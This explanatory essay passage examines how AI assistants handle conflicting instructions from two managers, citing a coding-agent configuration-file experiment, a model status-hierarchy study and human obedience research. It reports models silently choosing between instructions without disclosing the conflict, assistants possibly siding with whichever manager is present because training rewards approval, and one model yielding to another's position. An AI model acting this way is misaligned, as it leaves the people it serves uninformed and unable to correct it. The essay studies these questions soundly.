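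Fickinger and colleagues proposed that the machine should learn from people's work instead of their claims. In their model, people first do some of the work themselves and earn rewards from it, and then the machine takes over. To mislead the machine, a person has to make choices that earn them less while it is watching. If people earn a large enough share of the total rewards through their own work, each of them does best by acting honestly, whatever the others do.

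In a simplified version, suppose that Ruth loses $2,000 on each contract she handles misleadingly and gains $6,000 on each contract the misled assistant handles later. She does better by being honest only if she handles more than three contracts for each one she leaves to the assistant. That limits the remedy considerably, because a company buys an assistant so that its managers can do less of the work. The remedy also doesn't help with a single contract due at midnight, when the assistant has no earlier work to learn from.

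### Do models ask, choose or stall?

Tests in which two users of equal standing give an assistant opposite instructions are hard to find, as are tests of robots that two people command at once. The nearest evidence comes from coding agents, which write and edit software following configuration files where programmers set out a project's conventions. Two such files can contradict each other.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The main file contained an instruction to begin every function (a small unit of a program) with a particular comment, described as required by an audit system. In some sessions, a second file contained an instruction never to put comments inside functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the audit comment to 63.7% of functions without the second instruction and 64.1%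 with it. It never added the comment when there were no files.

McMillan's analysis favoured no effect of the contradiction by about 19 to one, and the experiment was large enough to almost certainly detect a fall of 10 percentage points. Sonnet produced code in every session, so it never stopped to ask which file to follow. It marked some functions and not others even when nothing contradicted the rule, so its doing the same under the contradiction isn't evidence of a compromise between the two files.

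Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes asked a question instead of writing code. It asked most often when it had the least guidance, in 20 of 50 sessions with no files, compared with 11 of 50 with one clear file and 7 of 50 with contradictory files. The contradictory sessions also differed in other ways, but these figures are no evidence that the conflict prompted the questions. Each session allowed only one request, so nobody could answer, and a question ended the work.

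The two files probably did not have equal standing. Claude Code reads the main file automatically but saw the second only because McMillan added a reference to it in the main file. The audit rule was also specific and came with a reason, while the other was a general style preference. A programmer who found both files might well have followed the audit rule too. To test whether the files had equal standing, McMillan would have had to swap the instructions between them.

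Other tests suggest that models usually choose without telling anyone. When Laddha and colleagues put conflicting instructions in separate messages, only some models tended to follow the later one, the one OpenAI's rule favors, and hardly any replies mentioned the conflict. If the assistant behaved like this, Ruth would not find out that Martin had stopped her contract until the customer rang to complain.

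### Which human findings carry over?

Models learn from human writing, which includes many stories of employees whose two bosses give them conflicting orders, so they have probably picked up something about how people behave in that position. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* describes an experiment in which two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rated the sentiment of film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could then revise their own. When one copy was labelled a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. The copies were identical, so the labels must have caused the difference.

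The seniority labels didn't always determine which model gave way. When GPT-4.1 nano was paired with a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker one gave way in 78% of trials, whichever was labelled senior. When the weaker model was labelled senior, both gave way about 75% of the time. If Ruth and Martin each had their own assistant and the two assistants had to agree, the better model might therefore persuade the other to accept its manager's position, or each might adopt the other's position. But these were small, old models giving opinions about films, and neither could give the other orders.

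Training on explicit rankings gives models a way to break ties, which Milgram's volunteers lacked when his two experimenters disagreed. A model trained to follow the later of two equal instructions doesn't need to work out who is in charge, so there is less reason to expect it to stop. Sonnet's behaviour fits this, although its instructors disagreed about comments in a program, which gave it much less reason to stop than Milgram's volunteers had when they heard a man shouting to be released.

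An assistant might also stop because its training already favours stopping. The volunteers probably welcomed an order to stop because they didn't want to hurt anyone, and a model trained to avoid irreversible actions could treat Martin's message in much the same way. Researchers could test this by making the hold the irreversible choice. For example, they could tell the assistant that an email will go out automatically unless the assistant cancels it, and that nobody can send a cancelled email again. An assistant that still did nothing would be favouring inaction, while one that cancelled the email would be following Martin.

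The findings about penalties probably apply least to AI assistants. Unlike a school superintendent, an assistant has no job to lose and won't have to face Martin at next week's meeting. But developers reward models during training for replies that people like, which might lead an assistant to favour whichever manager is in the conversation, much as Hofling's nurses sided with the doctor on the telephone.

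Long tasks seem to affect people and models differently. Most of Milgram's volunteers who continued past 150 volts went on to the maximum voltage, whereas McMillan found that the odds of Sonnet adding the audit comment fell by about 5.6% with each function it wrote, which would cut them by a little over 40% over ten functions. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the results, and it varied a lot from task to task. Still, it suggests that over a long afternoon's work, a shared assistant is more likely to stop following Martin's instruction than to follow it more consistently.

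People and models do not always act the way their answers to questions suggest. A company that wants to know how its assistant would respond to Ruth and Martin should therefore test it with both messages and a contract to send, using a test address in place of the customer's.
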